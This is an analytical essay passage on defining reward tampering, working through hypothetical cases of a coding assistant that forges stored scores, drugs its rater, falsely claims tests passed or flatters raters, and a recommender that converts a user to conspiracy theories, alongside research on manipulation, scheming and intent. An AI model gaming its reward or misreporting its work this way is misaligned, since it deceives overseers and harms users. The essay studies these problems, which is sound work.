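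Suppose an assistant doesn't know whether its user wants a quick summary or a full audit, and will hand in the same report either way. The report is worth 10 to someone who wants a summary and 4 to someone who wants an audit. If the assistant asks neutrally, each answer is equally likely, so its expected reward is (10 + 4)/2 = 7. If it instead prepares a loaded question, the user always answers "summary". Preparing the question takes time away from the report, which is now worth 9 to someone who wants a summary and 3 to someone who wants an audit, so the assistant gets 9. Its reward has gone up by 2, although the report is worse by either standard.

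The two ends of the series still differ even though small steps connect them, just as noon differs from midnight even though dusk is gradual. This objection defeats any version of the argument that gets from the drug to the honest explanation by small steps alone. The same reasoning in reverse would show that forging ratings is as innocent as explaining one's work.

The reply does not undermine the series' more modest conclusion that the boundary between machine and mind is a poor place to draw the line. Cases on opposite sides of that boundary can be more alike than cases on the same side. A robot that presses its own feedback button affects the reward in nearly the same way as one that drugs its user into pressing it. Drugging a user has little in common with informing one, except that both act on a person.

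The table also isn't a single scale. Its rows differ in at least three ways: how much later work the change affects, whether the rater ends up with a false belief, and whether the rater could notice and resist. These don't vary together. The drug needn't involve any falsehood, and a compliment can be sincere. Planted news may shift a rater's judgment of a thousand later answers, while a false assurance affects one. Someone who cares most about lasting damage would order the rows differently from someone who cares most about lying.

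### Four test cases

Four acts can be used to test any proposed definition of tampering. All of them involve the coding assistant that has attempted a bug fix and gets a score from 1 to 5.

- *Editing the stored score.* The fix fails, and the rater gives it a 2. The assistant opens the file of ratings and changes the 2 to a 5.
- *Drugging the rater.* The fix fails. The assistant, which also orders the office's supplies, has put something in the coffee that makes the rater approve of everything, and the rater gives it a 5.
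- *Giving the rater a false assurance.* The fix fails. The assistant writes that all the tests passed, and the rater believes it and gives a 5.
- *Truthfully explaining good work.* The fix works, but in an unfamiliar way, and the rater is about to give it a 2. The assistant explains why it works, the rater follows the explanation, and the score is a 5.

In each case, something the assistant did after finishing the code, or apart from it, raised the stored score from what would have been a 2 to a 5. A useful definition of tampering has to include the edited score and exclude the truthful explanation, since such explanations are a good part of what assistants are for. Few people would want to exclude the drug. The false assurance is more contested because it is an ordinary lie of the kind people tell at work every day. Many would call it deception or gaming and keep "tampering" for something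 more exotic. The argument from the five premises counts it as tampering because the lie changed a belief on which the reward depended.

### The same score in three ways

A developer looking only at the reward could not tell better work from flattery or altered records. Suppose that half of the assistant's bug fixes work, and that the rater gives each working fix 4 points and each failed one 2. The expected score is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.0. The assistant could raise it to 3.6 in three ways. It could get better at fixing bugs, so that 80% of its fixes work. It could flatter the rater, who then gives 4 points to 60% of the failed fixes as well. Or it could leave the rater alone and change 60% of the stored 2s to 4s.

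| Strategy | Fixes that work | Fixes the rater gives a 4 | Scores stored as 4 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 3.0 |
| Better work | 80% | 80% | 80% | 3.6 |
| Flattery | 50% | 80% | 80% | 3.6 |
| Forgery | 50% | 50% | 80% | 3.6 |

All three strategies raise the expected score by 0.6, and in every case the stored scores are 80% fours and 20% twos. An algorithm that learns only from these scores can't distinguish the strategies, so it will tend to reinforce whichever one the assistant happens to find.

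In the forgery row, the rater's verdicts differ from the scores on file by 30 points, the kind of gap that *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* measures. Flattery leaves no gap between the two, so to find it, someone has to run the programs and compare the results with the verdicts.

The same comparison distinguishes flattery from honest explanation. Suppose 80% of the fixes work, but the rater recognizes only 50% of all the fixes as working. A truthful explanation raises the share of fours from 50% to 80%, and the expected score again rises from 3.0 to 3.6. The explanation makes the rater's verdicts more accurate, whereas flattery made them less accurate. Developers can check this on a sample of programs. For an essay, or for advice whose results take years to appear, they may have no known result to compare with the rating, which is usually why they asked for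 a person's judgment.

### Same causal role, different gravity

"Manipulating a rater is tampering" can mean that the rater occupies the same position in the causal chain as a sensor or a register, so that training can reward changes to any of them. It can also mean that manipulating a rater is as serious as hacking the code. The premises and the numerical example support the first claim but have no bearing on the second.

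How clearly an act counts as tampering doesn't determine how much harm it does. An assistant that changes a 4 to a 5 in the log of a practice run is clearly tampering, because it has edited a stored score, but it may do no damage. People could die if an assistant falsely assures an engineer that the brakes passed inspection, even though it has only told a lie. *RH-Detect* similarly orders its categories from surface tricks to direct manipulation and concealment, but cautions that this order is not a scale of severity.

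Interfering with a human rater tends to be worse in one respect than taping over a camera lens, because it can harm the rater. Drugging a rater, for example, injures them even if the score never changes. Amodei and colleagues had this in mind when they wrote of coercion and harm. One can agree that flattery is trivial next to rewriting a reward function and still hold that both play the same causal role. But a writer who establishes this shared role and then uses the alarming word "tampering" to suggest that a compliment is a security breach has switched from a claim about causation to one about severity.

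### Exploiting a rater and changing one

A more technical objection is that much of what counts as tampering under this argument is only gaming, because the reward process stays the same. If raters already preferred confident answers, a system that learns to sound confident hasn't changed the raters.

This is plainly right for a system trained against a frozen reward model. Some researchers who study live feedback also prefer the weaker term. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up ratings and called the resulting manipulation "feedback gaming", but they grant that one could frame it mathematically as either gaming or tampering.

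Influencing the rater can be described as exploiting a fixed feature or as altering the rater, because "the rater" can mean a person's lasting dispositions or their state at the moment of the verdict. Suppose someone always becomes generous after a compliment. A flatterer exploits that existing disposition without changing it. But the compliment does change the person's mood, which affects the score, so if "the rater" means the person's state at that moment, the flatterer has altered the instrument just before it took its reading.

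Machines raise the same puzzle. If a robot holds a picture of a clean room up to a camera, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so in that sense the robot has changed nothing. Everitt and Hutter use this example. They avoid the puzzle by looking instead at the relationship between the observation and the features that matter for the task, and they call it tampering when the agent pushes that relationship outside its intended range. In their 2019 version, they also accept that tampering with a reward function's input is a special case of gaming. Someone could defend even the house robot in the shower by saying that its sensor had always been liable to short-circuit when wet. If "it was always like that" doesn't excuse the robot with the picture, it can't completely excuse the flatterer.

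There is still a useful distinction between exploiting a rater and changing one. One can test for it by showing the rater comparable work by somebody else after the system has dealt with them. If the verdict differs from what it would have been before, the system changed the rater, and the next user of that person's ratings inherits the problem. Otherwise, the system exploited the rater without changing them. A lie about one set of tests would usually leave the verdict on other work unchanged. A drug would shift it until the drug wore off, and a campaign to persuade the rater that testing is pointless might shift it for years.

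Two of the settings that Williams and colleagues built fall roughly on either side of this line. In one, a simulated user already wants to hear that a harmful habit is fine and approves of a chatbot that agrees, so the chatbot is rewarded for matching an existing preference. In another, the user is undecided about, say, trying a cigarette. If the chatbot's advice leads the user to try one, the simulated experience is pleasant and the user may rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot is rewarded partly for an experience it brought about.

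The test can miss tampering, as the company with the hidden emissions shows. Its shareholders seem unchanged because they judge other companies just as they did last year, but without the false data they would by now judge differently. Everitt and Hutter sensibly count preventing an update to the reward function as tampering, but then "changed" has to be measured against what would have happened otherwise. Someone has to choose which alternative to use, since the shareholders might have received accurate data, no data, or data from a system with no stake in their decision.

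The objection does expose a weakness in the premises. If every change in a rater's beliefs is a change in the reward process, then showing the rater a finished program changes the process too, because the rater now believes that the program exists. No system could earn approval without altering the reward process, and gaming would no longer be distinct from tampering wherever a live person gives the score. Good work and honest explanation are kept from counting as tampering only by the requirement that the reward be *unintended*, and the premises don't specify whose intention matters.

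## Defining tampering by what designers and users intended

The designers are the obvious people to ask, since they built the reward process and presumably know when they would trust it. One definition starts from that trust. The reward function that designers implement matches the one they intend as long as certain conditions hold, and an agent tampers with it by causing those conditions to fail. If $K$ stands for the conditions, the designers rely on

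$$K \;\Rightarrow\; \hat{R}(s) = \dot{R}(s)$$

and a tampering agent makes $K$ false. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the initial setting of the parameters reflects what the user wants, so the natural condition is that the diamond parameter stays at +1 and the rock parameter at −1. Stepping on the rock tile breaks it.

An intact reward function can still give the wrong reward if its input is misleading. Another definition covers this case, based on how an observation relates to the features of the world that matter for the task. Designers expect this relation to vary somewhat. For example, a camera's picture of a clean floor is darker at dusk. An agent tampers with the input when it pushes the relation outside the range the designers intended. Gluing a picture of a clean floor over the lens would do that, because the camera would show a clean floor whatever the real floor looked like.

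Everitt and Hutter give a looser definition in their 2019 version. An agent normally changes reality to match its objective, whereas a tampering agent "changes the objective to match reality". For example, an image classifier can earn reward by guessing labels correctly, or by making every label count as correct.

All of these depend on somebody's purposes. The conditions and the range are whatever the designers had in mind, and only a purpose can settle which part of the world is the objective and which part is the reality it applies to. The four test cases come out like this:

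| Test case | Breaks a condition the designers relied on? | Leaves the intended range? | Changes the objective to match reality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the stored score | Yes | Yes, if the file is part of the measurement | Yes |
| Drugging the rater | Yes, if they relied on a sober rater | Yes, the score no longer depends on the program | Yes |
| Giving the rater a false assurance | Only if they relied on raters knowing whether the fix works | Only if successful lies fall outside the range | Unclear |
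| Truthfully explaining good work | Only if they wanted raters to judge unaided | Only if they wanted raters to judge unaided | Yes, read literally |

Whether the false assurance counts as tampering depends on details that the designers may never have considered. It does if they relied on raters knowing whether the fix works, because the lie breaks that condition. If they relied only on raters being attentive and honest, the assistant has merely gamed a gullible rater. The stronger condition is awkward, though, because an assistant that submits a broken fix too intricate to follow would also be tampering, even if it claimed nothing, since the rater wouldn't know whether the fix works.

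Defining tampering as a change to the objective works poorly for the lie, because the program and the rater's standards stay the same and only the rater's beliefs about reality change. It works worse for the truthful explanation, which comes very close to fitting the definition because the program stays the same and the rater's verdict changes to match it.

If tampering means pushing raters' error rate outside the range the designers expected, the definition must also specify whether the rate has to rise or fall. Suppose the designers expect raters to mistake a broken fix for a working one between 5% and 15% of the time. Flattery that raises the rate to 60% is tampering under this definition, but flattery that raises it from 8% to 14% is not, although it is a milder form of the same act. An honest explanation that lowers the rate to 1% also counts as tampering unless the designers meant only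 an upper limit, even though no sensible designer would object to raters becoming more accurate.

### What a register has and a rater lacks

These definitions work well for a register because it is easy to say what it should contain, which is the number the rater clicked. Anyone with access to the register and the rater's click can check that they match. A camera comes with a data sheet listing the temperatures and light levels in which it works, but human raters have no such specification. Their guidelines typically explain what to look for in an answer, but seldom say which ways of changing their minds about answers are acceptable.

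Developers want raters to learn, so a definition of tampering can't rule out every change in how raters score. A rater who finds out that a common shortcut causes crashes should score it lower from then on.

Everitt and Hutter suggest in their 2019 version that the source of a change separates tampering by the agent from correction by the user and from accidents. This is easy to apply to a reward program, because a log can record who edited the file. But a change of mind after a conversation has no single source. If an assistant explains why a fix works, and the rater thinks it over and agrees, the assistant started the change and the rater completed it. The same is true if the assistant argues that testing is a waste of time and the rater is persuaded.

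Raters' views can also change without manipulation, and developers then have to decide which changes to respect. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks which preference an AI should follow when people's moral preferences shift over time. It distinguishes "legitimate" changes, such as those that leave people with well-formed preferences, from changes that developers might ignore because the people hadn't deliberated over all the information in front of them. To tell the two apart, developers need to know how the change came about, which they can't learn from the scores alone.

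*Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further and proposes numerical limits on how a system may change a person's preferences. It compares how those preferences develop under the system with how they develop under a baseline, such as a human tutor in education. The total divergence over a period must stay within a budget $B$, and no single step may shift the preferences by more than $\delta_{\max}$. The main concern is large or fast shifts that the system drives, especially when they leave the person worse off.

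Such a limit would catch a campaign that talks a rater out of caring about tests within a week. But it measures only how far a preference moves, regardless of why. Say the preference is the probability that a rater picks tested code over shorter untested code, and the cap on a single step is 0.2. Truthfully telling the rater that untested code has caused three serious outages might raise the probability from 0.4 to 0.9, which breaks the cap. Complimenting the rater each time they pick the short version might lower it by 0.01, and the assistant could repeat that for weeks before the budget ran out. Measuring the change against a good baseline helps here, since a human colleague would probably have mentioned the outages too. But the result then depends mostly on the choice of baseline, and somebody has to make that choice for every kind of task.

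### When the rater is also the standard

A company that pays annotators to judge code can still say what it wanted after the annotators change their minds, because the standard is what the company intended. But if the rater is the end user the AI is supposed to help, there may be nobody else who can say what was wanted.

Metrology had a similar problem. Until 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one metal cylinder near Paris. If someone had shaved a little off the cylinder, its mass would still have been exactly one kilogram, and the mass of everything else, measured in kilograms, would have gone up slightly. Physicists solved this by redefining the kilogram through a constant of nature, but there is no such constant for what a person wants.

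Suppose an assistant spends a month persuading a user that tests are pointless, and the user now sincerely prefers untested code. If the intended reward is whatever the user wants now, the observed and intended rewards still agree, and nothing counts as tampering. If it is what the user wanted a month ago, the two rewards differ, but they would differ just as much if the user had taken a good programming course and changed their mind for excellent reasons. Neither standard separates manipulation from legitimate learning. Everitt and Hutter want the user rather than the agent to decide which states of the world are good, but this requirement doesn't rule out the manipulation, because the user still decides after the month of persuasion.

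This is the most serious objection to treating the rater as a sensor. A sensor has no say in what it is for.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem into mathematical form. The usual model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, has a single reward function. Their *dynamic-reward* version has a whole family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state $\theta$ that the person can be in:

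$$\langle S,\ \Theta,\ A,\ T,\ \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta}\rangle \qquad\text{with}\qquad T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

$S$ contains the states of the outside world, $\Theta$ the person's possible cognitive states, and $A$ the system's actions. The transition function $T$ gives the joint probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state, so an action can change either or both. $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the value the person would assign to that step while in cognitive state $\theta$.

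A person can evaluate a step from a different cognitive state than the one they are in when it happens. For example, a sober person can have firm views on how others should treat them when they are drunk. One action therefore has several values, and the model is designed to leave open which one counts. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reachable reward function.

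### Bob and Diana

Their main example is a user called Bob and an AI that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his original state. Each version of Bob puts a value on each action:

| Action | Value to Bob as he was | Value to Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |
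| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |

Suppose Bob starts with his original views and the AI acts three times. If we score each step by how Bob values it at the time, doing nothing earns 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Showing him conspiracy theories every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, because Bob objects only at the first step. With two steps the totals would be 20 and 0, so converting Bob earns more only if the AI acts at least three times. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks add up reward in much this way, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

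The total of 100 combines Bob's judgments from before and after his conversion. The original Bob would value all three steps of conspiracy theories at −300 and doing nothing at 30. The converted Bob would value them at 300 and doing nothing at −300, and the two would not choose the same policy.

Most readers will side with the original Bob. Carroll and colleagues then use the same numbers in a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she assigns −100 to being nudged and +10 to being left alone. After exercising, she feels energized, assigns +100 to being nudged, and wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired and would refuse.

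Now the influence looks welcome, or at least defensible. It may still be paternalistic, since Diana might have good reasons to want peace, and Carroll and colleagues leave the case open. But no rule based only on the states, probabilities and rewards can make the AI leave Bob alone and also get Diana off the couch, because all three are identical in the two stories. The same table could even describe both a user who resents being drugged until the drug takes effect and a user who resents interruptions until the assistant explains the danger they were in.

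The original Bob could report a number worse than −100 if becoming a conspiracy theorist is really that bad for him. If he reported −171, the three steps of influence would total 29, one point less than doing nothing. But the converted Bob could then report 101 instead of 100, which would raise the total to 31, one point more than doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and note that the two Bobs could keep exaggerating with no natural end.

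Another option is to treat beliefs separately from preferences. Carroll and colleagues are sympathetic to this, because they find it strange to say that someone's reward function has changed when the person has only learned a fact. They mention evaluating every step as the person would with correct beliefs. That would settle two of the test cases. With correct beliefs, the broken fix gets a 2 both before and after the false assurance, and the working fix gets a 5 both before and after the explanation. But someone has to know what the correct beliefs are, which is feasible for a bug fix and much harder for political news. This approach also doesn't help with Bob if his values changed, or with a drug that affects mood.

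### Eight answers to whose evaluation counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what it means for an AI to serve a person whose preferences can change. Each is also a possible account of what the user intended.

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | What the AI does to Bob, starting as he was | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converts him | Favors making people easier to please |
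| Final reward | The person's at the end, for the whole period | Converts him | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Nothing | Can lock people into their first preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Nothing | Gives no credit for improving on that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no influence on how the person develops | Nothing | May forbid nearly every action |
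| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Nothing | Can still favor influence that pays at once |
| Privileged reward | That of one chosen cognitive state | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every reachable state, each of which must do at least as well as under inaction | Nothing | Often permits only inaction |

The last notion also requires the AI to choose a passing policy such that any other passing policy that does better for one cognitive state does worse for another.

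Five of the eight do not convert Bob, and because the mathematics is the same, they do not get Diana off the couch either. The two that would, real-time and final reward, also convert Bob.

A rule that defines "what the user intended" by the person's initial wishes, which seems the natural reading, can give an AI a reason to change the person's later preferences even though the rule ignores them. This can happen when the change is a side effect of getting what the person first wanted. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, and would hold to it even if it made him unhappy. He won't pursue it on his own, but an AI could motivate him. If he does become a poet, he will hate it. An AI that serves the initial Derek pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though the later Derek values that life at −10 per step.

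Optimizing a recommender only for immediate reward doesn't reliably prevent it from influencing users either. It can still learn to show clickbait, which gets a high reward at first, because users' later disillusionment doesn't affect the reward it optimizes.

Carroll and colleagues found that each of the eight notions either risks causing influence that people would object to or is so cautious that it can be impractical. Their examples are tiny and use invented numbers, so the comparison proves that each notion can fail but not how often it would. They remain cautiously optimistic, reasonably, because people help friends whose wishes change without having a general theory of how to do it. But people do this by drawing on a great deal of knowledge about conspiracy theories, exercise and friendship, and a definition of tampering that depends on such knowledge needs a source for it.

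### Why behavior can't settle it

Perhaps Bob had the same true preferences before and after his conversion, and the conversion only stopped him from acting on them. Those preferences would supply the missing standard if someone could infer them from his behavior.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone can't supply it. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behavior:

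$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any behavior $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, some planner makes the equation true, such as the planner that produces $\pi$ no matter what the person wants.

In their poker example, Alice holds a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he is betting very confidently. She calls, and either of two opposite motives could explain it. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be relying on his confidence as a sign that he has those cards.

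One would normally escape a result like this by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity makes matters worse. Among the simplest accounts of any behavior are that the person wants nothing and just acts that way, and that the person wants to do precisely whatever they do. An account in which the person wants the reverse of everything and is reliably bad at getting it is about as simple as the sensible one. The sensible account is more complicated because it has to include a long list of particular human biases. (The argument for that last step is informal, as they acknowledge.)

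In an appendix they apply this to manipulation, including drugs and coercive brain surgery. Take the user who used to insist on tests and now approves untested code. Three accounts fit everything the user does, before and after:

- The user is rational throughout, and now wants untested code.
- The assistant has taken over the user's judgment, and by coincidence the user's wants have changed to match.
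- The assistant has taken over the user's judgment, and the user still wants tests.

Only the last describes a person whose preferences the assistant has overridden. All three predict the same clicks in every situation, so collecting more ratings can't show which is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann do offer a definition of overriding. An action overrides a person's reward function $R$ if it puts the person in a situation where their behavior leads to high regret, meaning that it falls far short of the best that $R$ allows:

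$$\text{regret} = V_R^{*} - V_R^{\pi^a}$$

$V_R^{*}$ is the highest value attainable according to $R$, and $V_R^{\pi^a}$ is the value of what the person does after the intervention. If a year of tested code is worth 10 under the user's original preferences and a year without tests is worth 3, the regret is 10 − 3 = 7. If the new preferences are the real ones, the year without tests has no regret. So the definition works only after someone has decided which preferences are real.

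This measure also has no natural zero. Leaving a person less than perfectly rational counts as overriding them, and an AI could lower the regret by taking control and making the person pursue their own preferences flawlessly. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the formalism doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination", which most people would presumably say such an AI had violated.

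Manipulation can still be detected, for example through a blood test that reveals a drug or a message log that reveals a lie. The theorem covers evidence from behavior, but people routinely add other evidence and shared assumptions about what clouds a person's judgment. A designer who discards the ratings of drugged raters, for instance, assumes that the drug clouded their judgment. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and think future work could make some of them explicit.

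### Protecting parts of the rater in advance

The best reply for the designers is that they can list, before training starts, the parts of a person that the system must not use as a means to reward. They then don't need to rank people's changes of mind.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops this idea by dividing the state of the world into a robust part $s$ and a *delicate* part $z$. A state is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and if deliberate action on it can easily do harm, as with a person's political beliefs. "Imagine the unenviable task of writing down which user-preferences are desirable!" Farquhar and colleagues write. Their proposal lets designers skip that task, because they only have to mark the state as off limits. The system is then trained on the part of its reward that doesn't come through that state.

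They give several reasons why a reward for a state might be hard to specify, and most of them apply to raters. There may be no defensible ranking of the possible states, as with political views. Designers may not trust themselves to describe the ranking. They may be unable to enforce it if the state is the physical machinery that computes the reward, because a system that alters the machinery also alters the penalty for doing so. Or designers may want to keep roles separate, as judges do when they apply the law as it stands and leave its political consequences to others. This last reason applies especially well to paid raters. A company can declare its raters' moods off limits without a theory of which moods are best, for the same reason that it forbids managers to buy gifts for the auditor.

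This answers much of the objection that nobody has specified the rater. Designers mostly haven't, but they could, at least roughly. The list would readily include the stored score, the rater's body chemistry, and the rater's general standards. Including those standards covers the campaign against testing.

The rater's beliefs about the assistant's work are hard to classify. If designers protect them from any influence, the assistant may not give false assurances, but it also may not give truthful explanations, which raise the score by the same route. It would have no legitimate way to earn reward, since even a good fix earns reward through the rater's belief about it. If designers leave these beliefs unprotected, the assistant may explain its work truthfully, but it may also lie. Designers could protect the rater only against false beliefs. They would still have to say which changes of mind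 are good, though the line between true and false is easier to draw than most.

Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that removing the incentive to influence a state doesn't remove the influence. The system may still change the person as a side effect, which is safe only if the state is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do damage. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and others pull them in many directions. Proving that a given state is stable remains an open problem. Carroll and colleagues are more pessimistic, and point out that Farquhar and colleagues' simulation of a recommender system seems to show an unstable state. A rater's patience is probably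 unstable too, since very long answers can wear it down even if the assistant has no incentive to do so.

These limits look manageable for paid raters, because the company that writes the list also sets the standard. End users would have to write their own lists. Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who does roughly this. For the sake of her health, she asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget the rule and order fast food. The assistant would refuse if it followed her initial wishes, but place the order if it followed her wishes at each moment. Although Alice specified in advance which change of mind to disregard, the assistant still has to decide whether she is allowed to revoke that instruction.

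## Defining tampering by what the system intends

Another approach defines tampering by the system's aims rather than by what people wanted. On this proposal, a system tampers when it aims at the reward process instead of the task. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, compares such a system to an engineer who tries to get good performance reviews, as opposed to one who tries to make good widgets. Both engineers might make excellent widgets for years, but they would act differently when a bad widget would get a good review.

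People judge each other by their aims in much the same way. A cleaner who accidentally knocks a security camera out of position hasn't done the same thing as a burglar who turns it to the wall, even if the footage is equally useless. Applying this idea to software requires a definition of "aim" that doesn't depend on an inner life, and researchers have proposed several.

### What counts as an aim

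The least demanding is the instrumental goal that Everitt and Hutter look for in their diagrams, an event that an agent can cause to raise its reward. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, restate a more exact version from earlier work. An agent has an incentive to control some part of the world $O$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is a decision $d$ such that

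$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[U_{O_{D=d}}\big]$$

The left side is the utility the agent expects. The right side is the utility it would expect if $O$ responded as though the agent had chosen $d$, while everything else responded to its actual decision. Suppose the best policy for a coding assistant with a broken fix is to claim that the tests passed, which earns a score of 5. If the rater's belief responded as though the assistant had kept quiet, the score would be 2. The two sides differ, so the assistant has an incentive to control the rater's belief.

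A system with an incentive of this kind may never act on it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists limited data, too little training and low capacity among the possible reasons. The paper uses intent to identify the systems that reliably act on such incentives. A system intends a behavior if we can understand the system as engaged in "a reasoning or planning process" about how the behavior affects some objective. Intent is one of four elements of manipulation the paper discusses, along with incentives, covertness and harm.

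The main argument for including intent is that it excludes accidents. A system that tries random actions early in training might happen to tell a harmful lie that earns reward, and it seems odd to call that manipulation if the system doesn't repeat it. The argument against including intent is practical, since Carroll, Chan and colleagues report no consensus on how to measure intent or how much of it a definition should require.

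Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, offer something closer to a calculation. Roughly, someone who acts intends an outcome if they wouldn't have acted had the action made no difference to it. Ward and colleagues build on this. In simplified form, a system that follows policy $\pi$ when it could have followed $\hat{\pi}$ intends the outcomes $Y$ if

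$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\big[U_{Y_\pi}\big]$$

and no smaller set of outcomes meets the condition. $U$ is whatever the system values, and $Y_\pi$ stands for the outcomes as they turn out under $\pi$. The right side hands those outcomes to the alternative policy for free. If the alternative is then at least as good, getting those outcomes was the reason for choosing $\pi$.

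Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys someone else's car in the process. He intends the payment, because he wouldn't light the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway. The loss of the car is a side effect, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

The definition can distinguish between two assistants that behave identically. The first wants a high stored score. Repairing a bug takes 1 point of effort and gets it a score of 5, for a net value of 4, while leaving the bug gets it a 2. If the score of 5 were guaranteed, leaving the bug would be worth 5 and the assistant would no longer repair it, so it intends the score. The second assistant, which Carlsmith would call a "training saint", cares only about the program. It values a working program at 5 and a broken one at 0, so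 it also nets 4 from the repair. It would still repair the bug if the score were guaranteed, so it doesn't intend the score.

### Three systems

The proposal needs to distinguish between acts as well as between systems. Three systems are enough to test it. A reward seeker's goal is the stored number, and an approval seeker's goal is for the rater to think well of its work. The third system never represents the rater at all. Training has given it the habit of ending its messages with "All tests pass", whether or not any tests ran, because messages that ended that way got higher scores. It might also order the drugged coffee if earlier orders happened to precede high scores.

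The table shows whether the system in each act aims at some part of the reward process, including the rater. It covers the four test cases and an ordinary honest repair.

| Act | Reward seeker | Approval seeker | System that never represents the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the bug | Yes | Yes | No |
| Editing the stored score | Yes | Has no reason to do it | No |
| Drugging the rater | Yes | Yes | No |
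| Giving the rater a false assurance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Truthfully explaining good work | Yes | Yes | No |

Apart from one cell, each column has the same answer in every row. So the test classifies systems rather than the acts it was meant to classify.

### A reward seeker doing honest work

The reward seeker repairs the bug for the sake of the score, so the test counts the repair as tampering. The test could be corrected by requiring that the system aim at the reward process and not aim at the task, even as a means. Ward and colleagues' definition counts means as intended. In their example, a robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans and run the espresso machine, because it would skip either step if something else guaranteed the result. The reward seeker likewise intends the program to work as a means to its score, so the corrected test does not count the repair as tampering.

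The truthful explanation still fails the test. The program already works before the assistant explains anything, so the explanation can only serve to make the rater believe that the fix works. If the effort of explaining takes off half a point, explaining is worth 4.5 and saying nothing is worth 2. If the rater were guaranteed to believe that the fix works, saying nothing would be worth 5. The figures can be the same for a lie about a broken program, because the assistant intends the rater to hold the same belief and the inequality doesn't depend on whether that belief is true.

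The same gap appears in Ward and colleagues' example of their definition. A recommender earns 1 whenever its user watches something. The user is equally likely to want comedy or drama, and the recommender can infer which. It can match the user's preference or always show addictive content, and either policy earns 1 every time. Always showing comedy would earn 0.5 on average, but it would also earn 1 if the user were guaranteed to watch. Compared with that alternative, the system intends for the user to watch under both policies. Ward and colleagues label one policy "helpful" and the other "manipulative", so they must base the labels on something other than the intended outcome.

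Mixed motives cause a further problem, because what a system intends depends on which alternative we compare its act with. Suppose an assistant values a working program at 5 and approval at 3, and the effort of the repair subtracts 1. It submits a working fix with a compliment that wins the rater over, so its total is 5 + 3 − 1 = 7.

- *Compared with doing nothing*, which is worth 0, it intends both the program and the approval. A guarantee of one or the other would make doing nothing worth only 5 or 3, but a guarantee of both would make it worth 8.
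- *Compared with the same fix and no compliment*, which is worth 4, it intends only the approval, since a guarantee of approval brings that option up to 7.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get the same kind of reversal in an example of a man choosing between two jobs. They let the analyst choose the comparison and accept that people may disagree about the right model. Whether the flattering fix counts as aimed at the task at all depends on which comparison the analyst chooses.

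### An approval seeker gets what it wants

A system that seeks a rater's approval gains nothing from editing the stored score, but it has reason to drug the rater's coffee if that would win approval. It would still drug the rater if only the stored score were guaranteed, but not if the approval itself were guaranteed.

Developers treat the rater's verdict as a measurement of the system, but for an approval-seeking system, a favorable verdict is the goal itself. Drugging the rater achieves that goal directly, so the system needs no separate plan to corrupt a measurement.

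The formula gives no firm answer to whether the system intends the error, though one might argue that it must, since it set out to make someone approve a broken program. The answer depends on how the model divides events into variables, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show with a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Pulling a lever sends it around a loop of track where it will hit one man, and the collision will stop it. If the model has one variable for the trolley hitting the man and another for his death, the person at the lever intends the collision but not the death, because a collision the man survived would save the five just as well. If a single variable covers both, the person intends the death.

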